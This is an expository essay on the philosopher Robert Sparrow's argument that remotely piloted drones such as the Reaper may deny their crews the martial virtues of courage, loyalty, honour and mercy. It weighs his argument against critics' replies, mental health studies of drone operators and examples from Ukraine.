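# Robert Sparrow on drones, remote killing and military virtue

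## What does Sparrow ask about drones, and what are the martial virtues?

Robert Sparrow is a professor of philosophy at Monash University in Australia who writes about the ethics of new technologies, from stem cells to military robots. He helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, according to the biographical page *Prof Robert Sparrow*. He has long written about drones, which here means armed aircraft whose crews are not on board. His work on these weapons runs from two papers in 2009 to the chapter "Riskless Warfare Revisited" in 2021, according to his list of *Publications*.

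Sparrow's main text on the character of soldiers is *War without virtue?* (2013), a chapter in Bradley Jay Strawser's edited collection *Killing by Remote Control* (Oxford University Press). Accounts of military virtue usually start from people who risk their lives for their political community. Drones turn combat into a "desk job" in which the crew kills from the safety of its own country and needs neither strength nor an able body. Sparrow asks whether people who fight like this need a warrior's virtues, and whether they can acquire and exercise them.

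He had raised the worry in passing in a 2010 interview, *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*. After Jesse Kirkpatrick criticised the chapter, Sparrow reworked its discussion of courage in *Drones, courage, and military culture* (2015).

In his 2013 chapter, Sparrow considers only how drones affect the virtues, not whether using them is right or wrong. He means this argument to stand apart from his wider objections to drones. Lab Online's *Call to boycott killer robots* (2012) reported his appeal to engineers to stop working on military robots such as the Predator, and he had argued separately that drones make governments more willing to use force.

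### How a crew operates a drone

Sparrow's examples are two American aircraft, the Predator and the larger Reaper. The US Air Force retired the Predator in March 2018 (Cannady, *AF DCGS says goodbye to an old friend*). The Reaper still flies, but its fleet had shrunk to about 135 by mid-May 2026 and its production line has closed (Stassis, 2026, *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest*).

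According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet, the basic crew is a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a second crew member, who runs the sensors and guides the weapons. The aircraft carries infrared and daylight video cameras, a laser for marking targets and up to eight Hellfire missiles. A small team near the war zone handles take-off and landing over a direct radio link, and a crew in the continental United States flies the rest of the mission by satellite. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Reaper* page also describes the crew in the United States controlling the entire mission. Sparrow prefers "operators" to "pilots" because one person flies and another works the sensors or weapons.

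A Reaper can fly between set points on its own, but a human being decides whether to fire. For Sparrow, this distinguishes it from an autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Autonomous weapons raise the problem of who is responsible for a death that no person chose, which he had discussed in "Killer Robots" (2007). Remotely controlled drones don't raise this problem because, as Sparrow put it in the interview, the human being does the killing, using the device, and bears the responsibility. The work may therefore also develop or damage that person's character.

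Sparrow acknowledges the attractions of remote weapons. Voters in rich countries tolerate few casualties in wars of choice. Long surveillance allows more careful targeting, at least in theory, and drones generally cost less than the crewed aircraft they replace. Commanders also have a moral duty to protect their own troops as far as the mission permits. He expects drone use to grow for these reasons.

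### The warrior code

Sparrow begins with the US Marine Corps website as it stood in 2012. The Corps names honour, courage and commitment as the values that define a Marine, explains its motto *Semper Fidelis* ("always faithful") as a lifelong bond, and describes becoming a Marine as "a transformation that cannot be undone". Sparrow reads this as a role morality, a set of ethical demands that belong to a particular occupation. Because the Corps lists traits and promises a lasting change of character, he takes the morality to be a form of virtue ethics, which starts from what a good person is like. He calls this morality the warrior code. On this account, a good warrior cultivates and exercises the martial virtues.

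Armies already have extensive rules, but Sparrow draws on two old philosophical criticisms of rules to explain why they should care about character as well. Every rule needs interpreting before anyone can act on it, and soldiers often don't have time to work through a complicated set of rules. An example Sparrow gave when discussing robots in the 2010 interview fits the first point. An enemy tank is normally a fair target, but not if its crew has surrendered or it has just started towing a bus full of schoolchildren. Recognising such exceptions takes judgement, which soldiers develop through long practice that forms habits. Sparrow concludes that shaping character is the best way to make soldiers live up to the values behind the rules.

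The point about time applies less to drone crews, who may circle a target for hours while other people advise them, but the point about interpretation applies to them as much as to anyone. In *Ethics for Drone Operators*, Peter Olsthoorn, a scholar of military ethics, asks whether virtue education is the best kind for drone crews and, if so, which virtues it should centre on. Rebera and Wood (2025) describe a more radical proposal from other scholars that the ethics of war should shift from virtues towards rules, because weapons like these remove the risk that combatants used to share. Sparrow's character-based case against drones matters only if that proposal is wrong, or at least incomplete.

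Sparrow also considers a cynical reading of the code. Large organisations flatter themselves, modern armed forces fight over public perception, and ruling elites depend on persuading the poor to serve in their armies. Talk of warrior virtue may therefore be "essentially ideological", a way of keeping up support for the military rather than a true description of those who fight. Sparrow answers that such talk could not keep up support unless many soldiers believed it, so the ideas play a real social role either way. This shows that belief in the code is real, but not how far it governs what soldiers do in combat. On that point Sparrow says only that an influence on behaviour "seems likely", based on his argument about rules and habits.

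### Courage, loyalty, honour and mercy

Different services publish different lists of virtues. Sparrow picks four, without claiming that the list is complete.

Sparrow starts with courage, which he defines, following the Marines, as the ability to face fear and overcome it. He divides it into two kinds. Physical courage means standing up to the fear of pain, wounds or death. Moral courage means doing what is right when a different course is popular or prudent, and accepting the possible social and personal consequences. How the two relate is controversial. Olsthoorn has argued that they correlate weakly, if at all, and that military training should put more weight on moral courage. Sparrow keeps physical courage at the centre because in war, when one side will use violence to get its way, the other needs more than the courage of its convictions. He adds that someone paralysed by the thought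 of death may be unable to summon moral courage when it matters most. Olsthoorn could accept that, because a person may need physical courage to do right in extreme danger even if people with one kind of courage are generally not much more likely to have the other.

Sparrow defines loyalty as a readiness to take risks and make sacrifices for a person, a group or a cause. A soldier's loyalty is above all to the commander and other members of a small combat unit, and then to the service, the nation or the constitution. Armies depend on loyalty because dying for the group is almost never in a soldier's own interest. Loyalty to the larger institutions also supports discipline and makes coups less likely. Because Sparrow's definition includes risk, a drone operator who faces none has more difficulty showing loyalty.

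Sparrow uses "honour" to mean, strictly speaking, a sense of honour, which is a concern for how well one lives up to one's chosen ideals. This concern moves soldiers to risk their lives. It also leads them to respect *jus in bello*, the principles that govern how a war may be fought, and so to spare civilians and use only proportionate force. It helps them resist looting and rape, and may help them return to civilian life afterwards.

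Honour is also social. The group sets much of the standard, and its members measure themselves by imagining how their peers would judge them, so having the right peers matters a good deal. According to Sparrow, there is said to be no honour among thieves because stealing is nothing to be proud of and an honourable person does not let thieves decide what he or she is worth.

Mercy seldom appears in the official lists of martial virtues, but Sparrow adds it. A merciful person could justifiably kill or hurt someone but holds back out of compassion. A soldier who holds fire because the law forbids the shot is not showing mercy, since the shot would not have been justified. Neither is a soldier who holds fire merely because of an order to stop. Mercy matters to Sparrow because it helps to distinguish warriors from mere killers. He expects readers to find this odd, because armies train people to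 overcome their sympathies, and replies that a virtue can take different forms in a doctor and a soldier. He also concedes that some historical warrior codes did not value mercy in this way, but his claim is about modern forces that accept just war theory, the tradition that permits war only reluctantly and within moral limits.

### Why one brave act is not enough

Sparrow follows the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse in treating a virtue as a settled part of someone's character, which includes ways of feeling and being moved as well as ways of acting. A courageous person overcomes fear in a certain spirit and with a sense of what the situation calls for, and responds in characteristic ways to courage and cowardice in other people. Some philosophers add that courage counts as a virtue only in a just cause. Sparrow leaves that question open because his argument does not depend on it.

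People learn virtues much as they learn habits, by practice, and keep them by using them, so one brave act does not make a person courageous. They also need others around them who value the virtue, notice when someone shows it and hold up particular people as examples. Sparrow allows that an operator might act courageously while flying a drone, for instance by refusing an immoral order, but he doubts that the job offers what a lasting trait requires.

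Sparrow has to show that the work as a whole lacks the occasions, or the recognition, from which the virtue could grow. It is not enough to show that operators are safe on most days, because most soldiers are too. Nor can a critic refute him with a single story of an operator's bravery. In a session called *Virtue and the Reaper*, the U.S. Naval Academy asks future officers much the same question, whether the aviators who fly these aircraft can cultivate virtue through the task itself.

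### Older ways of killing at a distance

Soldiers killed from afar long before drones. Critics condemned the crossbow because it let peasants kill armoured knights, and many people who fire artillery or cruise missiles today never see those they mean to kill. If these weapons already let soldiers fight with little need for courage, it seems arbitrary to single out the drone. Olsthoorn, in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, reports that the dominant view within the military is that using unmanned systems is not very different from bombing from high altitude. Sparrow showed some sympathy with this view in 2010, when he called the complaint that robots make killing easier by allowing it at a distance "rather weak" and suggested that drone operators might be more reluctant to kill than artillery gunners, because they usually see what happens to the target.

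By 2015 Sparrow had three replies, which he says vary in strength. The first concerns physical risk. Bombers crash, friendly forces shoot them down by mistake, and guns blow up or draw enemy shelling. Even where such accidents are rare, armed forces design these weapons for roles in which the crew may die, so a bomber crew, unlike a drone crew, can find itself on a dangerous mission. The American war with Iran in 2026 illustrates the difference. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists at least 45 Reaper drones as reportedly lost, none of which had anyone aboard. In the same campaign, friendly fire destroyed three F-15E fighters over Kuwait, and a refuelling tanker crashed, killing all six of its crew.

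Sparrow admits that the reply about risk works well for bombers but less well for cruise missiles. He grants that ordering a cruise missile strike on a target chosen from satellite photographs is hardly more dangerous than firing a Hellfire from a Predator. Ever since the telegraph, some staff officers have helped to fight wars from almost complete safety. Sparrow concludes that perhaps the older methods deserve the same scrutiny, which is the opposite of what his critics intend. This is a fair defence of asking the question, but in making it he gives up any claim that safety alone makes drones a special case.

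Sparrow thinks the combination of physical distance and a close view is new. A drone operator in Nevada looks down on a street in Afghanistan. The closest precedent is the sniper with a telescopic sight, who also studies people unaware of being watched and then kills them. But the sniper is in the theatre of war, where the enemy can shoot back. Sparrow argues that removing this risk makes the old unease about snipers many times greater.

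Of the three replies, this one best distinguishes drones from other weapons, because a bomber crew doesn't have the drone operator's close view of the target, and a sniper, who may have that view, isn't safe. It also complicates Sparrow's own case, because someone who watches a man for weeks, kills him and then sees in detail what the missile did may have something to fear, even from another continent.

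## Can drone operators show courage?

On 13 February 2013 the US Defense Secretary, Leon Panetta, announced the Distinguished Warfare Medal, a new decoration for people such as drone crews and cyber specialists, who affect a battle without being present at it. It would reward "extraordinary achievement, not involving acts of valor" (official wording, quoted in Nextgov, 2013). The Pentagon ranked it just below the Distinguished Flying Cross and above both the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart, which goes to those wounded or killed by the enemy.

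The Veterans of Foreign Wars (VFW, 2013) objected to the ranking. It agreed that people far from the fight were having an immediate effect on it, but insisted that medals for direct combat "must mean more than medals awarded in the rear". Chuck Hagel, who became Defense Secretary two weeks after the announcement, cancelled the medal on 15 April on the advice of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Garamone, *Hagel eliminates Distinguished Warfare Medal*, 2013). In his memorandum, Hagel reserved the existing combat medals for people who "incur the physical risk and hardship of combat", perform acts of valour, or are wounded or killed in combat (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Distinguished Warfare Medal Eliminated*).

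Operators received a smaller honour instead, an "R" for "remote" worn on certain existing medals. The U.S. Air Force presented the first ones in July 2018, according to its *Air Force awards first Remote device*. The rules exclude any act that exposes the person to hostile action. One of the pilots honoured kept his drone over a battle after bad weather drove every crewed aircraft away, then fired four Hellfire missiles at fighters attacking friendly troops. Staying would have taken physical courage in a crewed aircraft, but the weather could not hurt a remote pilot.

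Sparrow opens both of his 2015 papers on courage with the cancelled medal. He takes the dispute over it as a sign that many Americans, both military and civilian, doubt whether operators are really "at war".

### Nothing to fear

Sparrow argued in 2013 that courage requires something to fear. Neither a crash nor the enemy can hurt a drone's crew, so operators don't need physical courage. They also have no chance to show it, and so can't acquire it through practice.

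Perhaps operators need moral courage instead, since they may kill the wrong people if they fire, and soldiers on their own side may die if they don't. Sparrow answered that surgeons, paramedics, pharmacists, police officers and rescue workers also make life-and-death decisions. Many of them are present when someone dies as a result, so they arguably need more courage than an operator does.

A defender of operators can reply that a surgeon does not set out to kill anyone. Sparrow accepted this up to a point, noting that police officers sometimes have to shoot and that a rescuer may have to sacrifice one person to save several. But he questioned whether deciding to kill takes courage when the victim is far away. The belief that it does depends on a popular idea that people are naturally reluctant to kill, which is most plausible when killer and victim are face to face. A defender of operators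 cannot simply assume that the idea also holds for someone who has seen the victim only on a screen, because that is the point in dispute.

Sparrow concluded that operators do not need physical courage and "arguably have little need for moral courage". He allowed that they may need more moral courage than artillery gunners or bomber crews, because they see much more of the people they hit.

Sparrow's comparison with surgeons supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. If surgeons need moral courage because lives depend on their decisions, drone operators need it for the same reason. The comparison shows only that moral courage does not distinguish warriors from other people, which is close to the position he took two years later.

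### Kirkpatrick's objections and Sparrow's answers

Jesse Kirkpatrick, of George Mason University, accused critics of drones, and Sparrow in particular, of two mistakes. They count only bodily injury as a risk, although people also need courage to face psychological harm and moral danger. They also overlook risks that operators face. An operator who does the right thing may lose a career, a reputation, close relationships or peace of mind.

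Sparrow called this the most thorough case yet for operators' courage. He answered it in *Martial and moral courage in tele-operated warfare* (2015), a commentary drawn from his longer chapter of the same year.

Before turning to Kirkpatrick's arguments, Sparrow considered the risk of an attack on the base. A well-armed enemy would probably fire cruise missiles at the bases from which crews fly drones, and reporting for duty would then take physical courage, from janitors and office staff as much as from the crews. In the wars America was fighting at the time, a militant group might have tried to attack a base in the United States for the propaganda value. But these bases are heavily guarded, and Sparrow thought the crews were arguably safer than ordinary American citizens. He added that if the crew of a stealth bomber faces no greater risk, they may need little physical courage either.

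Sparrow conceded more about psychological injury. Mental wounds can disable a person as badly as physical ones, and operators now know that the job may cause them. He accepted that doing the job knowing this "arguably requires significant courage". But he compared this courage to that of people in demanding civilian jobs, because military chaplains and psychologists run a similar risk and the enemy does not inflict the operator's injury.

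He also changed his position on whether obeying an order to kill can show courage. In 2013 he had found the evidence ambiguous. Some reports described traumatised crews, while others described crews eager to attack, whose trainers had to remind them that they were not just "shooting electrons". By 2015 he had read accounts by and about operators who struggled with what they did, often after watching a person for weeks. He concluded that at least some operators kill reluctantly and show moral courage in doing so. He called this courage arguably "martial", because doctors and aid workers may have to let people die but do not have to choose to kill them.

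Kirkpatrick also held that an operator may need moral courage to refuse an immoral or illegal order, and Sparrow agreed. Kirkpatrick answered Sparrow's commentary in *Reply to Sparrow* (2015), published in the same issue of the *Journal of Military Ethics*.

### An order to fire on civilians

Suppose an operator in Nevada has watched a group of people around a truck for three hours. The commander thinks they are fighters and orders a strike, but the operator has seen them unload food and play with children, and believes they are civilians.

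The operator is in no bodily danger, so refusing takes no physical courage, but it may end a career or lead to prison. Drone crews are often close-knit, and this operator will have to keep working with people who may feel betrayed. The operator could also be mistaken, in which case the people around the truck may go on to kill soldiers whom the strike would have saved.

Some features of the job make refusing an order easier for a drone operator than for a marine on patrol. The system records the video and the conversation, so a commander has reason to be careful about giving illegal orders, and the operator can expect to have evidence at a trial. Nobody is shooting at the operator, so terror and rage are less likely to affect the decision. Sparrow adds that operators' ties of loyalty are weaker than those of a squad under fire. In 2013 he used these points to argue that operators rarely need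 moral courage. In 2015 he repeated most of them but no longer drew that conclusion. Because an operator who refuses still risks a great deal, and usually more than one who obeys, Sparrow called refusal "the epitome of moral courage" among operators.

Now suppose that the operator fires with dread, against his or her own judgement. This person has overcome a strong reluctance to kill, but has not shown moral courage, which requires doing what is right. The killing must also be justified, or the operator must at least have good reason to think so. Sparrow writes in a note that if courage requires a just cause, that might be bad news for American operators, because the invasions of Iraq and Afghanistan were arguably unjust.

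A real crew that won the "R" device faced an easier version of this choice. A truck with a heavy machine gun kept driving out of a garage, firing towards friendly forces and driving back in. The crew were arranging a strike when they noticed a large group of adults and children across the street. They judged that the enemy fire was not yet effective, waited until the truck had returned to the garage, and then destroyed it with their only missile. The crew acted carefully and humanely, but the U.S. Air Force describes the delay as their own choice and mentions no order they had to defy, so the story is better evidence of good judgement than of moral courage.

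### What makes courage martial?

By 2015, Sparrow agreed that operators can show and cultivate courage, including moral courage. He still held that most of this courage is not martial courage, the kind distinctive of warriors. He argues that operators may fight wars but don't "go to war", and may kill people but don't engage in combat. He supports this by pointing to people who run the same risks but whom nobody would call warriors. His examples do not all support the same idea of what "martial" means.

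If missiles threaten a base, the janitor who comes to work is as brave as the drone pilot, but it would be odd to call the janitor's courage martial. Bodily danger from the enemy is therefore not enough for martial courage. Presumably the person must also be taking part in the fight. The pilot is taking part, so a pilot who flies missions under missile attack could have martial courage, and the example counts against drone operators only while their base is safe.

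Sparrow also mentions that medics may suffer psychologically from what they see, and he is right that we would hesitate to describe their readiness to face this suffering as martial courage. But some medics also face bodily danger. Desmond Doss, an American army medic in the Second World War, refused on religious grounds to carry a weapon and received the Medal of Honor for rescuing wounded men under fire on Okinawa. It would be strange to deny that he had martial courage, though he killed nobody. His case supports Sparrow's view that bodily danger in combat is central to martial courage. It also casts doubt on his suggestion that an operator's moral courage becomes martial because the job involves killing.

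Sparrow asks whether drone operators show martial courage when they refuse illegal orders. Military lawyers, accountants and supply officers may also have to disobey such orders, perhaps more often than operators do, because large bureaucracies invite corruption. But nobody is likely to order an accountant to kill, so the operator's refusal seems more martial. Sparrow sees a paradox here, because if refusing to kill shows martial courage, people who desert or refuse to serve on moral grounds should have the most of it, and he thinks it "stretches the imagination" to say so.

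Sparrow does not consider that one could escape this paradox by calling an operator's refusal to fire on civilians martial without saying the same of the objector's refusal. The objector rejects the soldier's role, whereas the operator may be trying to perform it properly, since the warrior code forbids killing civilians.

Sparrow ends by conceding that operators may, at most, need a distinctively martial moral courage when they kill fully aware of what killing means. His stronger claim is that a crew on a safe base has no occasion to show courage in the face of wounds and death. He values that courage partly because the need for it may make people slower to go to war.

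### What studies of operators' health can show

How many operators kill in full awareness of what they are doing is a question of fact. Sparrow relied on two American mental health studies for the evidence available in 2015.

Jean Otto and Bryant Webber published a study in the Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center's *Medical Surveillance Monthly Report* (2013) that compared medical records from October 2003 to the end of 2011 for 709 Air Force drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. They counted new cases of twelve outcomes, from depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) to counselling for marital problems. The yearly rate was 25.0 per 1,000 drone pilots and 15.9 per 1,000 of the others. But more of the drone pilots had deployed several times and had a history of mental health problems. After Otto and Webber adjusted for these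 differences and for age and length of service, the drone pilots' rate was 1.1 times the other pilots' rate (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.5), which is not a reliable difference. Only three drone pilots had a new diagnosis of PTSD.

These figures are weak evidence about the effects of remote killing by itself. Most of the drone pilots had previously deployed as pilots of crewed aircraft, and only 82 had never deployed. Pilots also have a reason to hide symptoms, because a diagnosis grounds them and costs them flight pay. And the comparison left out sensor operators, who watch the same strikes.

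Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators*, avoided some of these problems with an anonymous online survey. They questioned 1,084 Predator and Reaper crew members, including sensor operators and intelligence coordinators. About three-quarters of the participants had no combat experience before they joined drone crews. They rated 17 symptoms over the past month, and 47 (4.3%) gave answers that met the symptom criteria for PTSD. Chappelle and colleagues compared this with rates of 10% to 18% among military personnel returning from deployment.

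About half of the operators did not take part, and the survey relied on self-reports rather than clinical interviews. It also did not establish which events caused the symptoms. A later study, *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), examined 715 operators who had been exposed in real time to at least one traumatic event, and 6.15% of them met the symptom criteria for PTSD. Some operators clearly suffer, but most do not report symptoms at this level.

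Long hours may explain part of the distress. In the 2014 survey, people who worked more than 50 hours a week were over twice as likely to meet the PTSD criteria as those who worked less. Otto and Webber also cite earlier surveys of drone crews in which 19.5% of those on the armed Predator and Reaper reported high emotional exhaustion, compared with 33.0% of those on the Global Hawk. The Global Hawk is an unarmed surveillance aircraft, so its crews' exhaustion cannot come from firing weapons.

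Kirkpatrick cited PTSD among drone operators as evidence that they need moral courage to kill. Sparrow replied that people can be traumatised by something they did without any qualms. He suspects that this is fairly common, and that the memory is so painful partly because they remember how untroubled they felt. An operator's trauma therefore does not show that they had to overcome moral fear in order to kill.

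A high rate of moral injury among drone operators would not settle whether they show courage, because an operator may come to see a killing as wrong only after doing it. Moral injury is lasting distress at having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. Sparrow notes the psychologist Michael Matthews's argument that operators cannot, strictly speaking, have PTSD if the diagnosis requires direct experience of a traumatic event, though they may still suffer moral injury. Sparrow himself would count witnessing such an event as enough. Neither of the two studies he relied on measured moral injury. One was a survey that asked about such things as bad memories, avoidance and poor sleep, and the other used records of standard diagnoses and counselling codes.

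People who defend both drones and the courage of their crews often say that operators make better moral decisions because they are calm, and also that killing troubles them deeply. Sparrow points out in a note that the first claim counts against the second. Both can be true, since a person may feel no fear for their own life and still dread killing someone else. But that dread could also cloud an operator's judgement, which weakens the case for calm decisions. Operators who feel neither fear nor dread may decide calmly, but they have little to overcome, and they may be growing callous. Sparrow faces this problem too, because he relies on the operators' calm when he argues that they can refuse illegal orders more easily. To settle it, researchers would need to know what operators feel before they fire, and they can't learn that from a health survey months later.

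### Crews within the enemy's reach

Olsthoorn writes in *Ethics for Drone Operators* that drone crews "do not seem to need any physical courage at all". Sparrow was more careful in 2015, pointing out that their safety depended partly on the weakness of America's enemies, who could not strike an air base in the United States.

The war in Ukraine supports his caution, though he was thinking of missiles aimed at distant bases. Many crews on both sides fly small, short-range armed drones, so they have to work near the front, often from cellars and dugouts, where artillery, bombs and other drones can reach them. Both armies hunt drone crews because a skilled crew is harder to replace than a cheap aircraft. Crews may also come under attack on the way to and from their positions.

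Drone operators near the front have good reason to fear wounds and death, and facing that fear is physical courage by Sparrow's definition. It also looks like martial courage, because the enemy seeks out these operators for their part in the fighting, whereas a janitor on a threatened base is in danger because of where he or she works. In this respect they are more like Sparrow's sniper than like a Reaper crew.

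Rebera and Wood argue that the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine shows that martial virtues still play a crucial role in ethical decisions. Their argument is a good reason not to dismiss those virtues in all drone warfare. But it does much less to show that a Reaper crew in Nevada can acquire them, because the Ukrainian pilots often face danger that the Reaper crew does not.

Sparrow's argument about physical courage therefore applies only to crews who work far from the fighting, against an enemy that cannot hit them at that distance. The small team that launches and lands a Reaper near the war zone may be within range of enemy missiles even while the crew in the United States is safe.

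## Do drones erode loyalty, honour and mercy, and does the loss spread?

Much of Sparrow's case about loyalty, like his case about courage, depends on the operators' safety. A drone crew far from the war works together but, as Sparrow sees it, does not fight together, and none of its members will die because a colleague let the others down. He thinks this separates drone crews even from others who kill at long range. A B-52 crew flying beyond the reach of air defences, or sailors firing cruise missiles from a ship, could still be killed by their own weapons, so they depend on the people who look after those weapons.

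Operators also have little to give up for one another. Even when a crew destroys an enemy position just in time to save soldiers on the ground, Sparrow thinks it has shown no bravery and undergone little hardship. Operators can be loyal to their service by working long hours or turning down a better job, but so can civilian employees, and he does not consider this martial loyalty. Distance also makes it harder for loyalty to grow. The people who launch and refuel the aircraft are often on another continent, and the crew may never meet or speak to the troops it protects. Sparrow admits that air and artillery crews have long supported troops they do not know, and claims only that drones take this separation furthest.

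Sparrow accepted in 2015 that drone crews are often close-knit, though he thinks loyalty binds them less than it binds a squad under fire. Both can be true, because people who share a room and a shift for years can become close without ever risking anything for one another. But this closeness weakens his earlier claim that operators have little opportunity to develop loyalty. An operator who stands by an unpopular colleague, even though it harms his or her own career, makes a sacrifice for a comrade. So does one who keeps flying, knowing the psychological risk, because troops on the ground need cover. Sparrow discussed this risk in connection with courage but did not ask whether facing it could also show loyalty.

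Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, object that there is little reason to limit loyalty to the people beside you. Drone crews protect comrades who are far away, and basic training already teaches loyalty to the regiment, the army and the constitution. Sparrow could accept this, since he lists similar objects of loyalty himself. His doubt concerns sacrifice, so a better reply would point to operators who accept psychological harm for the sake of distant troops.

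Weaker loyalty to the group may also do some good. In *Ethics for Drone Operators*, Olsthoorn points out that such loyalty causes misconduct and leads people to cover it up. He would like armed forces to promote loyalty to a professional ethic as well, and he thinks operators are well placed to practise it because they can protect civilians at no extra risk to themselves. His example comes from Peter Lee's writing on Reaper crews. On her first day supervising a crew, an acting sergeant insisted that a "parcel" on the back of a Taliban target's motorbike was a child, and she was right, though everyone else present disagreed. Her kind of loyalty makes people better at resisting their comrades but no readier to die for them, which is a large part of what armies want from loyalty.

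### Honour and other people's judgement

Sparrow begins his discussion of honour with the case for drone operators. Their work is difficult and can be worthwhile, since it may save soldiers and spare civilians. They can do it well or badly, technically and ethically, so they have standards to live up to. Because they are calmer, they may follow the laws of war better than soldiers in battle.

But he also worries that if operators face fewer obstacles to acting well, they have less reason to cultivate a sense of honour, and may lack an honourable character even when they act well. This may do no harm while conditions stay calm. It would matter if they later served somewhere frightening, or if they watched an enemy kill soldiers they were supposed to protect and wanted revenge.

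Sparrow notes that his next worry suggests a greater need for honour. Operators may never visit the country where they kill people or meet anyone who lives there. Without any human relationship to those people, they may be less inclined to restrain fear, hatred or anger when these do arise.

Drone operators also lack some of the support that a sense of honour needs from other people's judgement. The approval of comrades is not worth much when they are doing the same thing whose honour is in doubt. Soldiers can also look for approval from the enemy fighters they face and from local civilians, who may value the care they take. Operators meet neither group, and Sparrow finds it hard to imagine their targets respecting the way they fight. He grants that the same is true of anyone who fires a long-range weapon from outside the country.

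How much operators lose depends on how much other soldiers care what these outsiders think. Sparrow concedes that warriors more often imagine the enemy's opinion than find it out, and an operator can imagine it too. Olsthoorn gives reasons to doubt that armed forces encourage the habit. The US Army's definition of respect seems to him to cover only colleagues. He also cites the ethicist Timothy Challans, who recalls that early drafts of the Army's 1999 leadership manual made respect for the enemy central to the idea of respect, but the final version left it out. If soldiers on the ground also care mostly about one another's opinions, Sparrow has found a general weakness in military honour that drones merely worsen.

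Rebera and Wood respond only to a different worry, that killing people who cannot shoot back is dishonourable in itself. They point out that soldiers may lawfully fire on a fleeing enemy who could regroup and attack again.

### Mercy through a camera

On Sparrow's definition, mercy takes both the freedom to spare someone and compassion. He doubts that operators have enough of either.

Drone operators have less freedom partly because a drone can stay over its target long enough for many people to study the pictures and give an opinion. Since the crew is in no danger, these people can also reasonably expect it to wait for orders. Sparrow calls this targeting "by committee". An operator who only carries out the committee's decision has little opportunity to show mercy.

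In reply to a similar argument, Rebera and Wood say that military operations have long divided the work among analysts, planners, lawyers and those who fire, and that each of them still has to use judgement. The acting sergeant's story supports them, because her judgement prevailed against a room full of colleagues. But she was preventing a mistake, which everyone present had reason to avoid. An operator who asked the same colleagues to spare a lawful target out of kindness would be asking for something quite different.

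Suppose an operator in Nevada has permission to fire at a fighter who has been laying mines. The man hears the aircraft, runs, and crouches behind a wall with his arms over his head. He has not surrendered, so the law still allows the shot. The operator asks to break off, the commander agrees, and the man lives. This could be mercy only if the man's terror moved the operator to spare him. The motive was care for civilians if the operator asked because children had come into view, and it was tactical if the operator hoped the man would lead the crew to the fighter's own commander.

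Sparrow is not sure it would be mercy even then. He thinks of compassion as a response to a particular person in a particular place and time, as when a soldier sees the terror in an enemy's eyes and does not shoot. Perhaps today's cameras show too little for this, because the operator sees a small figure crouching but not the face. Better cameras could fix that.

Sparrow also considers a more radical claim, that no image could ground real compassion, even one as clear as the view from a metre away. The claim would have to rest on a moral difference between a person and a representation of a person. Sparrow finds it plausible but says he has no room to defend it, and refers readers to Jerry Mander's *Four Arguments for the Elimination of Television* (1978).

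Rebera and Wood have the opposite intuition, that people feel compassion for victims of war, disease and poverty whom they cannot see, hear or name. Sparrow could call this compassion abstract, as he does a bomber crew's compassion for its enemies.

Sparrow's later work makes the radical claim harder to defend. In 2013 he doubted that any camera could convey the "moral reality" of people half a world away, but in 2015 he wrote that operators, because of what they see, arguably have a much better sense of "the moral reality of killing" than the pilots of crewed aircraft. If operators can learn from a screen what it means to kill a man, they can presumably also see that he is afraid.

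Sparrow fears that the work may deprive drone operators of opportunities to show mercy and so make them callous over time. Unlike bomber crews, who do not see the people they might have spared, drone operators may watch terrified, helpless people die in circumstances that would normally call for mercy. Even if operators hold fire out of concern, Sparrow says, their relation to these people may be too abstract for the choice to count as merciful.

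That last step is doubtful. Operators who often hold fire out of concern are practising concern, whatever we call it, so by Sparrow's own account of habit they should become more compassionate. His fear is more convincing where the committee decides. If an operator pities a man but has no say and must kill him anyway, he has a strong reason to stop feeling pity.

### Surrenders to drones in Ukraine

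Rebera and Wood's main evidence that remote crews can show mercy is the capture of Ruslan Anitin, a Russian conscript, at Bakhmut in May 2023. Ukrainian drones had hunted him along his trench. McCluskey, Dean and Voitovych report for CNN, in *Ukrainians were ‘ready to eliminate’ Russian soldier before dramatic surrender, commander says*, that a drone with explosives was ready to kill him when he threw his gun aside and raised his hands. The pilot dropped a note telling him to follow the drone if he wanted to surrender, and Anitin followed it to a Ukrainian position. The pilot told the Wall Street Journal, "I still felt sorry for him."

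The pilot's pity is evidence against the claim that no image can be a basis for compassion. But sparing Anitin may not have been an act of mercy, because soldiers are forbidden to kill an enemy who has surrendered. Ukrinform's *Russian soldier surrenders to Ukraine’s drone near Bakhmut* quotes the drone company's commander, Yurii Fedorenko, calling the decision "a charitable act". But he told CNN that his side ordered Anitin to surrender because he had thrown away his weapon and signalled that he would give himself up.

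Accounts of who made the decision also differ. According to McCluskey and colleagues, the pilot said he chose to spare Anitin after watching him plead. DroneXL (2023), drawing on the same Wall Street Journal story, reports that the plea reached a brigade control centre, where a colonel ordered, "Try to take him alive." If so, the pilot did not make the decision alone.

His captors were near the fighting, unlike a crew in Nevada. Romanenko (2023), in *Occupier surrenders to Ukrainian drone near Bakhmut*, places the drone unit on the Bakhmut front and says infantry and reconnaissance soldiers escorted the prisoner. Rebera and Wood acknowledge in their notes that Ukrainian pilots are in almost constant danger near the front, and that Sparrow's arguments do not fit all drone crews.

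That danger weakens their example as evidence about courage, but it matters less for mercy. Sparrow's doubt about mercy concerns seeing people through a camera, and the pilot watched Anitin through one. Still, a small drone hovers close enough for a soldier to plead with its crew and for them to drop him a note. A Reaper flies too high for this, and its target may not know that anyone is watching.

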